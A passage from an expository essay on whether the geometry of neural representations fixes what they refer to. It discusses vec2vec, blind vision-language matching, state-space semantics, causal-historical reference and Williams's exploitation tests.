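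Jha and colleagues removed most of this help by working with whole passages. An embedding model turns a passage of text into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space into another's, using a million passages for each model and no passage in common. Three requirements guide the training:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator must learn to defeat it.
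- A vector translated into the other space and back must end up close to where it started.
- The similarities among vectors must survive translation.

In their main test, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 65,536 new passages into another model's space, in batches of 8,192. They then checked how often the nearest of the batch's 8,192 vectors in that space came from the same passage as the translated vector. For models built on different base networks, this happened 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about once in 8,000 tries by guessing. The rates were equally high for models that share a base network, but those results are less informative because the untranslated vectors already matched 99% or 100% of the time.

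Matching was less accurate on unfamiliar material. On 8,192 medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation.

The match was easier to find because both sets of training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the two sets of vectors covered the same topics in the same proportions. A stricter test would train the translator on texts about different subjects. Selecting runs and tuning settings also helped, because training was unstable. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, and for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero without carefully tuned settings. The method is blind only if researchers make such choices without consulting the true pairs.

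Dar's simpler version shows more directly what the geometry contributes. It groups the vectors in each space into clusters, computes the similarities among the cluster centres, and searches for the ordering of one set of centres that best fits the other. Dar conjectures that the clusters correspond to themes that recur in both collections. The method uses the matched centres to compute a first rotation of one space onto the other, then refines that rotation by matching each vector with its nearest neighbours. A single round often fails, so Dar pools many rounds and chooses among orderings by their fit alone. Dar reports that the method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 passages instead of two million. If so, much of the difference between embedding spaces is close to a rotation.

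### Matching photographs with words

All the texts in these experiments were in English or went through models trained on language, so the spaces might match because of shared writing habits. Vision models offer a more independent comparison. Li and colleagues had failed to align vision models with language models without labelled pairs, but Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) succeeded with much smaller sets in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*.

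They averaged each vision model's vectors over the photographs in a category, such as cats or aeroplanes, and each language model's vectors over several phrases naming it. Then they looked for the pairing of categories with the smallest Gromov-Wasserstein distance. With ten categories, most of the 32 vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, did best, reaching 80% on one collection of photographs and 100% on another with the same ten categories.

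The quality of the search made a large difference. In one comparison with ten categories, the two solvers that always found the best pairing matched every category correctly, while two common approximate solvers found worse pairings and matched only 34% and 38% correctly. Failures in earlier work, including Li and colleagues', may therefore be due as much to the search as to the structures. But even the improved solver by Schnaus and colleagues could guarantee the best pairing only for sets of up to about 40 categories, while Li and colleagues worked with thousands of words.

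For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues chose subsets from 100 categories, using the true pairing to find those in which visual and linguistic distances agreed best. They matched many of these subsets accurately up to a size of about 40, after which accuracy declined. The result shows that some groups of 40 categories have closely matching structures, but it does not show that a blind search could align any 40. Some categories made the match worse whenever they were included, and Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as another source of ambiguity.

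The smaller tests also relied on human labels, because the researchers needed them to average the photographs by category. In a separate experiment, they matched photographs to names without using labels. An algorithm clustered the photographs by their vectors, and the search paired the clusters with ten category names. The best combination of models gave 51% of the photographs the right name, against 10% by chance. This is far from accurate enough for a useful classifier, but it is the clearest evidence so far that the coarse geometry of vision and language can connect pictures with words without any labelled pictures. People still supplied the ten names and knew that the photographs showed those ten kinds of thing.

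### From a pairing to an interpretation

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as a security risk. An attacker who steals a database of vectors from an unknown embedding model can translate them into the space of a known model, where existing methods can recover some of the original text. In a test with 50 emails, another AI model judged that the recovered text revealed information about up to 80% of them. The attack works because the attacker can give the known model any text and observe the resulting vector. If both models were unknown, the attacker could match the two sets of vectors perfectly and still have no way to tell what either was about.

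The labels on Lässig's reference table serve the same purpose as the attacker's known model. Without the labels, the search would pair the neurons of the dropout networks just as accurately, but nobody could tell from the result that the networks had anything to do with digits.

Lässig anticipates part of this objection and replies that the method discovers structure in the networks rather than imposing it. That is true of the pairing, which the experimenter did not choose. Lässig also argues that the structure can reveal the domain. A classifier identified from the output weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network was trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. But the classifier was trained on networks whose training data Lässig knew. It sorted new networks by their resemblance to these labelled ones, so it relied on labels for whole datasets.

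A unique match pairs the items in two structures. If one structure already has an interpretation, the pairing can transfer it to the other, sometimes for thousands of items at once. The interpretation has to come from another source, such as a network's training labels, an encoder that someone can run on known texts, or people's understanding of the word "cat".

Towns and colours do not need interpreting, but a researcher who matched internal states with them directly would still need a reason to choose towns over dates with the same spacing. The successful blind matches have all paired one set of representations or judgements with another. When Kawakita's group tried to match people's judgements with colour coordinates instead, the search did little better than guessing.

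## Arguments that a place in a similarity space fixes meaning

A blind match can carry an interpretation from one structure to another, but someone has to supply the interpretation first. Defenders of structure respond to this problem in different ways. Some hold that a state's place among other states makes up most of its content. Others think text and perception are similar enough in structure that a system could find the referents of words by itself. Others argue that a system can have meaning without reference, so a missing referent matters less than it seems.

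### State-space semantics

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a neural network's activation space captures similarity of meaning, because states with similar meanings lie close together in it. Philosophers call this view state-space semantics.

1. A network that learns to sort its inputs comes to have similar states for things it treats alike.
2. A state's position among the others explains which things the system groups together or confuses.
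3. A state's content is therefore its position. A state is the concept *dog* because it lies near *wolf*, further from *cat* and very far from *bicycle*.

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) mentions evidence for the second step. People largely agree about which concepts are similar, and they recognise a word faster when a related word has just appeared. But the third step does not follow from the second, because systems that respond to different properties can have identical geometries, as the shape and texture networks did.

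Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in 1992. They argued that two people's *dog* states can occupy the same position only if the two spaces have the same dimensions. If one person's space has an axis for furriness, the other's must have one too. But saying what an axis stands for is already a claim about content, so the theory presupposes what it is meant to explain. They also objected to the theory's holism. *Wolf* and *bicycle* get their content from position as well, so the content of every state depends on the content of all the others. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

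### Distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell replied that nobody needs to identify the axes, because two spaces can have the same distances among their points even if their dimensions differ in number and meaning. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, repeats one of their toy examples. One network has a single hidden unit, which takes the values 0, 50 and 100 for three things. Another has two hidden units and represents the same things as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second, and the two sets of distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.91. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced this calculation to neuroscience ten years later as RSA.

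To test the idea, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three formats encoded light intensity at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number, from 001 to 627, in a list ordered by colour, so it contained some information about the category but none about the light itself. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and used only two kinds of input, list numbers and light intensities at 61 wavelengths.

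| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same format, different random starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Different formats for light intensity | Above 0.8 |
| Same format, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light intensities and list numbers, second experiment | About 0.3 |

Networks of different sizes clearly reached similar geometries. These geometries were not copies of the inputs, since distances between inputs correlated with distances between hidden states at only 0.23 for light intensities and 0.33 for list numbers. The result for different "species" is less impressive because the three light formats were already similar before training, with correlations between about 0.6 and nearly 1. The hardest test compared light intensities with list numbers, whose inputs had almost nothing in common. These networks scored somewhat below the others' 0.8 in the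 first experiment and only about 0.3 in the second. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the drop to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test this.

All the networks also learned the same five labels. With so few categories, networks that merely separate the five groups will match on many of the distances, so the high scores are evidence of a coarse match.

Even so, the method answers the objection about dimensions by showing that "the same position" can make sense for systems with different numbers of units. But Laakso and Cottrell assumed that researchers can label each state with the stimulus that produced it, so they relied on causation to pair the items. Churchland also accepted a role for causation. In 1998 he wrote that a state gets its content from its position relative to other contentful states and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. His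 mature theory therefore does not explain reference by structure alone.

### Similar content and identical content

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that even a good measure of similarity could not serve as a theory of meaning. Such a theory must specify when a sentence is true. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" was not true while he was comatose. Explanations of behaviour also depend on exact content. Imitation diamonds resemble diamonds, yet someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble one without a tiger, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone walking through it.

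Another of their arguments, that similarity does not carry over when words combine, is less effective against Churchland. In their example, *cat* is similar to *leopard* because both are felines, and *leopard* is similar to *explosion* because both are dangerous, but *cat* is not similar to any part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage". The example changes the basis of comparison halfway through, whereas a single table of distances keeps it constant.

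The deathbed example is harder to answer because measured matches are rough. In Li and colleagues' study, the exact word was rarely the nearest one to a visual concept. If a state matches our concept *dead* no better than that, it might equally well be about dying or being unconscious. Churchland's defenders can say that two people share a concept to the degree that their geometries match. This is a reasonable way to compare how people think, but reference does not usually come in degrees, so being 90% similar to *dead* does not make a state refer to death.

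People also have different experiences, so their beliefs about dogs, say, vary, and these differences may shift the *dog* state without changing what it is about. Fodor and Lepore call this the problem of collateral information. Calvo Garzon argues that Laakso and Cottrell did not address it, because their networks all learned from the same samples. His example uses networks that add two numbers between 0.0 and 0.5. One network might learn from five well-spread examples, and another from a larger set in which most of the sums lie between 0.2 and 0.4. He predicts that the two would arrange their states differently even if both learned to add, much as a dog breeder and someone who has met few dogs might both recognise dogs but think of them differently.

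Calvo Garzon did not train these networks. Huh and colleagues later found that capable vision models come to share neighbours, which counts against his prediction where broad categories are concerned. But Koepke and colleagues found poor agreement among close neighbours, as he would expect.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops Churchland's approach but relies less on position. He proposes that clusters of states, rather than single points, carry content. He also holds that the content depends partly on the circumstances in which the system developed, so two networks with the same clusters could represent different things.

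### A Quinean reply to matching geometries

Calvo Garzon's main argument applies Quine's "gavagai" example to Churchland's criterion. When a network processes a sentence word by word, its states trace a path through activation space. Churchland proposed that two networks have the same concepts if one network's paths can be rotated, shifted or reflected to coincide with the other's.

Calvo Garzon imagines a network trained on an unknown language in which speakers say "blanco gavagai" when they see a white rabbit and "blanco gato" when they see a white cat. Three more networks learn rival English translations of these sentences.

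| Network | "Blanco gavagai" | "Blanco gato" |
|---|---|---|
| A | There is a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
| B | There is an undetached part of a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
| C | There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part | There is a white 99% undetached cat part |

A part that makes up 99% of a rabbit is white in roughly the same cases as the whole rabbit, so it avoids the problem Evans raised with the white tail. Calvo Garzon expects network B to fail Churchland's test because it treats "white" differently for rabbits and cats. He expects networks A and C to pass because both treat "white" uniformly, as the unknown language does. Geometry would then give no reason to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "99% undetached rabbit part".

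This too is a thought experiment. Churchland replied that network C would have to master fractions, parts and wholes, which would put extra kinks in its paths. Calvo Garzon answered that ordinary English has words for these, so a network trained on the whole language would also have to master them. That is true, but the two sentences about the white rabbit still differ in length, and their paths might differ too.

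A proxy function avoids the difficulty. If we leave network A unchanged but reinterpret its *rabbit* states as standing for large rabbit parts, and reinterpret its other states to match, every path and distance stays the same. The geometry therefore gives no reason to prefer the usual interpretation.

Churchland could appeal to the causal part of his theory. Calvo Garzon replies that whenever a rabbit affects the network, so does a large part of the rabbit, and no observation can separate the two. This reply counts against appeals to causes in general, but only for things that always occur together. Rabbits, unlike dogs, regularly produce the *rabbit* states, so causation can exclude dogs. On Churchland's theory, then, a state is connected to rabbits largely by causation, and the geometry mainly describes how the system relates rabbits to other things.

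### The octopus and the colour radio

For a language model trained only on text, the causal connection is much less direct. Bender and Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the messages, but it never sees the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders while posing as the other. Bender and Koller argue that, however convincing its replies, the octopus does not know what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

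They expected the octopus's pretence to fail when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fight off an angry bear with some sticks. Søgaard replied in 2023 that language models already gave decent advice on such problems. He added that these questions test experience more than language, since many English speakers could not design a coconut catapult either. Both replies are convincing, but they concern behaviour. Even if the octopus gave excellent advice about bears, it would still be an open question whether its states refer to bears.

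Søgaard's main argument addresses reference directly.

1. People use language to talk about a relatively stable world as they experience it.
2. The statistics of which concepts occur together are therefore similar across languages, and similar to the patterns found in perception.
3. So the vectors that a model learns from text are nearly isomorphic to perceptual representations.
4. An algorithm can therefore match words with perceptual representations without any labelled pairs.
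5. Such a match is enough to establish what the words refer to, so reference is probably learnable from text alone.

He illustrates it with a radio that contains a language model and a camera with a single pixel. From talk programmes, the radio learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in slightly different ones. Over time, its arrangement of colour words comes to resemble the camera's arrangement of colours. The radio can then match each word to pixel values, although nobody has ever told it which colour the camera is detecting.

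Søgaard also ran an experiment with BERT-Large, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and ResNet152, a vision model. He used a small sample of matching images and words to learn a linear map from the vision model's states to the language model's states, then tested the map on other concepts. For 68% of these concepts, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates, and larger language models did better.

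The experiment supports a shared coarse geometry, but it relied on supervision. People chose the labelled pairs, and ResNet152 had learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories. Søgaard calls this weak supervision and expects that algorithms will eventually need none. In the fuller study by Li and colleagues, which he co-authored, every method without labelled pairs failed.

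### From matching to reference

The first two steps of Søgaard's argument are plausible as generalisations, but people mention some facts less often than others. They rarely say that a banana is yellow, for example, because everyone knows it. Søgaard acknowledges such reporting biases but thinks a good language model can correct for them. A word can also have a stable pattern of use without referring to anything, as "dragon" does.

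The evidence for near-isomorphism is mixed. Søgaard cites successful translation of words without a dictionary, Abdou and colleagues' study of colour words, and a finding that larger models arrange place names more like a map. But dictionary-free translation failed for some distant languages, and the colour match was modest.

The fourth step needs a structure without symmetries as well as a close match. Søgaard makes an exception for colour words spaced evenly on a sphere, but the exception should cover any symmetric arrangement. Four colours at the corners of a non-square rectangle are not all equally far apart, yet they can still be paired perfectly with colour words in four ways. Real vocabularies are probably irregular enough to avoid exact symmetry, but so far blind alignment of vision and language has worked only for small sets.

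Even if all of this succeeded, the radio would not have learned from text alone, because it needed the camera to provide something to match the arrangement of words with. A language model without a camera has the arrangement but nothing to match it with. Søgaard has since raised the possibility of starting language models from trained vision models, which would fill this gap by adding a source of information besides text.

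The fifth step, from a perceptual representation to a thing, is the most doubtful. An algorithm that correctly pairs the word "lemon" with a vision model's state for lemons links the word to lemons only if that state was already about them. A wax lemon may produce the same visual state, but "lemon" does not refer to wax fruit. Some further account must explain why the state is about lemons rather than anything that looks like one. Søgaard says he takes no position on exactly how reference is fixed, and that grounding a word can mean connecting it with a conceptual representation instead of a physical object. If so, his argument establishes at most a connection between two sets of representations, which is weaker than reference to things in the world.

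"Learnable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an observer with access to the world could use a model's geometry to work out what its words refer to. Scholars decipher extinct scripts in a similar way, and they can succeed because the words already had referents for the people who wrote them. "Learnable" could also mean that the model itself comes to refer to those things, but the observer's success would not show this. A scientist can work out from tree rings when droughts occurred, but people would not ordinarily say that the tree refers to those droughts.

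Søgaard could answer that the radio does its own deciphering. If it then said "yellow" whenever its camera pointed at something yellow, we could naturally say that its word refers to yellow things. This seems right, but the radio would then have a causal link to colours and a use for the word. Williams likewise requires that a system exploit a structural correspondence to succeed at some task, so the correspondence alone would not be enough to fix meaning.

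### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment assumes that reference determines meaning. They instead favor conceptual role semantics, on which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. A concept's role consists of relations among internal states, and language models trained on text acquire many such relations. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that researchers have to settle the matter by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective.

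Examples such as the Tooth Fairy support the view that a term can have meaning without referring to anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the position with the concepts *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*. People, like language models, do not learn these concepts directly from perception, and a model can learn their relations to other concepts from text. *Prime number* is probably the best case for the theory, because there may be little more to a number than its relations to other numbers. *Quark* is a weaker case, since physicists use the word to refer to particles they investigate with accelerators.

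According to the same work, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what understanding requires. Someone who accepts that a model has mastered the role of "coconut" can still doubt that its internal state for the word refers to coconuts.

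Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion does not resolve that doubt. If meaning does not depend on reference, showing that a model has meaning does not show that it refers to anything. Their argument could support the claim that a state has content, but not line 3 of the argument from similarity, which assigns each state a particular referent.

Conceptual role may also need some connection to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that this holds even for inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning depends on the inferences it takes part in. To use "This is a cat" properly, a speaker must be able to say it in response to a cat, and other sentences must be able to lead to action. If these connections are part of a concept's role, relations among internal states are only part of that role. Otherwise, two systems could share every role while one dealt with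 towns and the other with dates, and the theory would imply that their states mean the same thing.

A similarity matrix would be a poor record of conceptual roles even if, as a defender might argue, that consequence could arise for a handful of states but not in a system as rich as a human mind. People infer that a dog is an animal, but they don't infer that an animal is a dog. A similarity matrix omits this difference because the distance between *dog* and *animal* is the same in both directions. "Hot" and "cold" often have similar word vectors because they occur in similar sentences, even though a person who learns that the soup is hot will conclude that it is not cold.

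## Causal history and use as what fixes reference

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in everything except one substance. The liquid that fills its rivers and falls as rain looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, which he called XYZ. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) retells the story, setting it before anyone on either planet knows chemistry. People on both planets call the liquid "water" and believe the same things about it, but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth who analysed the local rivers would be right to report that Twin Earth has no water.

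Mandelkern and Linzen argue that chemists discovered what water is made of and did not change the meaning of the word "water". They are answering a possible objection that the word meant "clear, drinkable liquid" on both planets until the discovery changed its meaning. If they are right, the relations among a speaker's words and beliefs do not determine what "water" refers to, because those relations are the same on both planets.

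### Two networks with the same weights

The argument is simpler for artificial networks, because two of them can be exactly alike. Suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on the texts written before the discovery of chemistry, which are identical on both planets. The models have the same design and starting weights, and they receive the texts in the same order. Training is arithmetic, so the two models end up with identical weights. The state for "water" is the same vector in both, the RSA score is 1.0, and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0. If each state refers to the stuff that its training texts were about, one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, and nothing inside the networks shows which state refers to which substance.

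The same point holds for a more ordinary pair of networks. Two offices have networks with the same weights, each trained to give the gap between any two of the numbers 0, 10, 30 and 70. In one office the numbers are kilometre posts along a road, and people use the network to find distances. In the other they are years since 1900, and people use the network to find lengths of time.

A defender of structure who replies that neither network refers to anything concedes that structure is not enough for reference, since the language models have all the structure that their texts could give them. A better reply is that the states for "water" share a content, something like "the clear liquid in the rivers around here", which structure does determine. This explains why people on the two planets think and act alike. However, the description picks out H₂O only for someone on Earth, and relations among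 a speaker's internal states do not determine which planet the speaker is on.

### Reference through the history of a word

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that a name's history fixes what it refers to. Someone first gives a thing its name, others learn the name from them, and a chain of uses connects that first naming to the present. Mandelkern and Linzen note that this is a simplification, because many words have no single moment of naming.

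They illustrate it with a logic student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, their trail would look like Luke's message but would not refer to anyone, because no history of use would connect it with Peano.

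Speakers can also rely on experts to fix what their words refer to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. The speaker's word refers to beeches because other people have long used it for beeches, and because the speaker is willing to let botanists correct them.

The usual argument against reference in language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, and a symbol's form does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form does not determine reference, but observe that a model's inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use". The history of "Peano" fixes what Luke refers to even though he, like a model, has no access to that history. A model trained on the sentence Luke read might therefore also say something false about Peano.

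They do not claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, and they think the way chatbots converse with people counts in favour of membership. If membership requires drawing ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, that requirement should not exclude language models, which learn connections between words more readily than they learn anything else.

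Intentions are a more serious obstacle. Ostertag (2025) points out in *Language Models and Externalism* that Kripke required more than a causal chain. Kripke held that people who pick up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Luke's case shows that speakers don't need to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, but they may still need the more modest intention to use a word as others use it. Training makes a model continue sentences much as English speakers would, but a tendency to conform is not obviously an intention to do so. Ostertag thinks one could respond by showing that models have such intentions or by denying that reference requires them, but he considers neither established.

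Ostertag also argues that history alone leaves too many candidates. It explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since only H₂O figures in the word's history on Earth. But wherever people have used the word for H₂O, oxygen was present too, so the same history cannot explain why "water" does not refer to oxygen. Appealing to chemists does not fully solve the problem, because their use of the word varies. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept an ordinary mixture of isotopes, but may not accept it for an experiment that is sensitive to them. A theory must then specify which of the experts' uses everyone else defers to. Ostertag acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen never say outright that history is sufficient. His objection therefore limits their argument without refuting it, since history still rules out some candidates, including XYZ and Gödel.

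The theory also suits words like "Peano" and "water", which name things someone could have pointed to, better than "democracy", which has a long history of use but did not begin with such an object. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, responded to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which looks for meaning in the speaker's mind rather than in causal chains that lead outside it.

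Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the words a model produces. The word "violet" could refer to violet because English speakers use it that way, while the internal state behind it only serves to handle the word. Whether the state itself is about a colour depends on what it does in the network.

### Correspondences that a system relies on

Many philosophers hold that a structural correspondence can give internal states content if the system exploits it, meaning that its processing relies on the correspondence and that this explains its success at some task. Nicholas Shea developed a detailed version of this view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended a related one in 2017.

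Suppose a delivery robot has internal states at 0, 1, 3 and 7 for the towns K, L, M and N, which lie at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 70. Before each trip, it takes the difference between the states for its starting point and its destination, and charges its battery for ten kilometres of travel per unit of difference. For the trip from L to N, it charges for 60 kilometres and arrives. If an engineer moves the state for N from 7 to 5, the robot charges for only 40 kilometres and stops 20 kilometres short. The robot's success therefore depends on its states being spaced like the towns.

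Use also determines that the states refer to towns rather than dates, because the battery runs out on the road and nothing about the year 1930 affects how long it lasts.

Place cells may work in a similar way. In several models of how rats plan routes, the place-cell network runs "offline", while the rat is not moving along the route. The network finds a short path to a goal because cells for neighbouring places excite one another strongly. If these models are right, the rat's success depends on how well the connections between its place cells match the layout of the maze.

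However, a closer match is not always better. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) repeat a warning from the 2017 paper that a representation which resembles its target too closely becomes as unwieldy as the target. It may also capture accidental details that make its predictions worse.

### Williams's two tests

Drawing on Shea, Williams uses two tests for whether a language model exploits a correspondence. One of them, causal sensitivity, is whether relations among the internal states affect later processing. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour and happen to be ordered by hue like some set of things in the environment. The hues would preserve the relations among those things, but they would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

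Distances in activation space are better candidates than hues, but the system might not use them either. Baker and colleagues point out that a system can leave information unused even when it is relevant to the system's goals and easy to decode.

To pass the other test, success relevance, a system must do better at its task because its states correspond to this particular domain. Williams's frog, whose neural distances happen to match those among asteroids in a distant galaxy, fails because the layout of the asteroids makes no difference to whether it eats. It could still pass the test of causal sensitivity, since its brain might be sensitive to the neural distances.

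### Adding the vector for a capital

The best evidence of causal sensitivity that Williams discusses comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a specific vector to its current state, which changed the answer it would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

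The researchers then extracted the vector and added it to the model's states for other prompts. When the model was about to name China, adding the vector could make it output "Beijing" instead, and when it was about to name Somalia, it could output "Mogadishu". The same vector therefore worked for many countries, as one would expect if the model used a regular relation between countries and capitals.

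The intervention did nothing in 37% of cases. In many others, it moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next words without making it the answer. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

These results show that adding the vector matters, but not that the model compares states with one another. Williams speculates that the model might calculate the step from France to Paris and then apply the same step to Poland. To test this, researchers would have to intervene on the relation between two states. In most interventions, they change a single state and observe the result, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022 to trace how a model recalls facts.

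Changing a relation between states changes at least one of the states, so the experiment needs a control. Suppose the state for France is (2, 1) and the state for Paris is (2, 4), so the step from France to Paris is (0, 3). If the state for Poland is (5, 1), the same step leads to (5, 4), which is the state for Warsaw.

| Intervention | France | Paris | Step | Where the step from Poland leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
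| None | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | (5, 4), Warsaw |
| Move both by the same amount | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (0, 3) | (5, 4), Warsaw |
| Move Paris only | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | (0, 5) | (5, 6), somewhere else |

If the model relies on the step between two states, shifting both by the same amount should not change its answer, but shifting only one should. If the answer changes in both cases, the model is responding to the states themselves. Results from real layers would be less clear-cut, but the comparison distinguishes sensitivity to a relation from sensitivity to the states it relates. Researchers would need to repeat it for every kind of relation, because a model that uses the steps between states may not use the distances between them.

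### Colours or colour words

Suppose a model trained on text passes the first test with its states for colour words. Those states could still match colours only because they match word statistics, which is the rival explanation Williams raised for the colour study. Testing more colours would not decide between the two explanations, because the resemblance between colours and the use of colour words is not a coincidence and would hold for the added colours too.

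Williams proposes looking for cases where the two structures differ. In ordinary text, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's states to match either the true capitals or the word pairs more closely, and see which change improves performance more. If the network relies on a correspondence with capitals, matching the capitals should help more in some layer.

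Chen and colleagues (2023) ran something close to half of this experiment. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the states of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the states for city names towards or away from the values the probes associated with the correct location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying which country a city is in. Pushing them towards the correct values helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already performing near their best.

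The result is good evidence that those directions matter to the answers. It does not show that the models exploit a correspondence with places, because the researchers did not make the same adjustments for a structure based on word use. Williams also questions Chen and colleagues' decision to count an answer as correct if it was true, since these models had learned only to predict text. We have to know what the models' task is to decide whether truth is the right standard for them.

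### If Poland moved its capital

Williams illustrates the difficulty by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. When asked for the capital, the model still outputs "Warsaw". It fails if its task is to state the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

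The model's weights and answer are the same under both descriptions of its task, but the description determines whether the state behind the answer is out of date about Poland or accurate about English text. So an observer who could freely choose the task could also choose the state's content.

To avoid this, Williams follows Shea in looking at what made the behaviour persist. Shea says this can be natural selection, contribution to an organism's own survival, or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because many of those things were flies, which feed the frog. The task is therefore to catch flies, and a frog that swallows a small, black, flying speck of dirt has failed at it.

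For a language model, the corresponding process is training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights based on the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. This process doesn't penalise a false continuation if it is the likeliest one. Many companies then fine-tune the model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. People often prefer an answer because it is true, so truth helps to explain why the model's behaviour persists. On Williams's view, saying "Warsaw" after the change is a mistake for the fine-tuned model but not for one that only predicts text.

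The distinction is less sharp than it looks. Raters can reward only what they believe is true, so if they share a false belief, training will reinforce the false answer as firmly as a true one. Training history therefore ties a model's success to the facts where the raters knew them, and elsewhere perhaps only to the raters' opinions.

The task alone also doesn't determine the content. A model that only predicts text might still compute the real capital first and then adjust its answer, for example when it continues a passage by someone who is bad at geography. A fine-tuned model, on the other hand, might produce true answers from word statistics alone. Only interventions like those with Sydney and Canberra could show which correspondence a model uses.

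### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from the interpretation people give them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same question about the vectors inside language models. It first distinguishes five things researchers call "grounding".

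| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images of dogs, or other sensory and motor representations |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker in the conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds connect representations with each other and leave open what any of them is about. In these terms, matching colour words with camera states gives sensorimotor grounding to Søgaard's radio. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that relational grounding allows indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something outside the network has to explain why a system has one that suits our world.

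They illustrate the distinction with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers train a network on recordings of millions of lives until it can convincingly continue any recording. The network's words would be linked as richly as possible to sights, sounds and movements. But the network would have learned only to predict recordings, much as a language model learns to predict text, so those links would not guarantee that its states are about anything beyond the recordings.

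For referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on two conditions that recur in philosophical theories of representation. A state must carry information about something in the world because of a causal connection with it. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state for carrying that information. This selection allows for error because it gives the state a function. For instance, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

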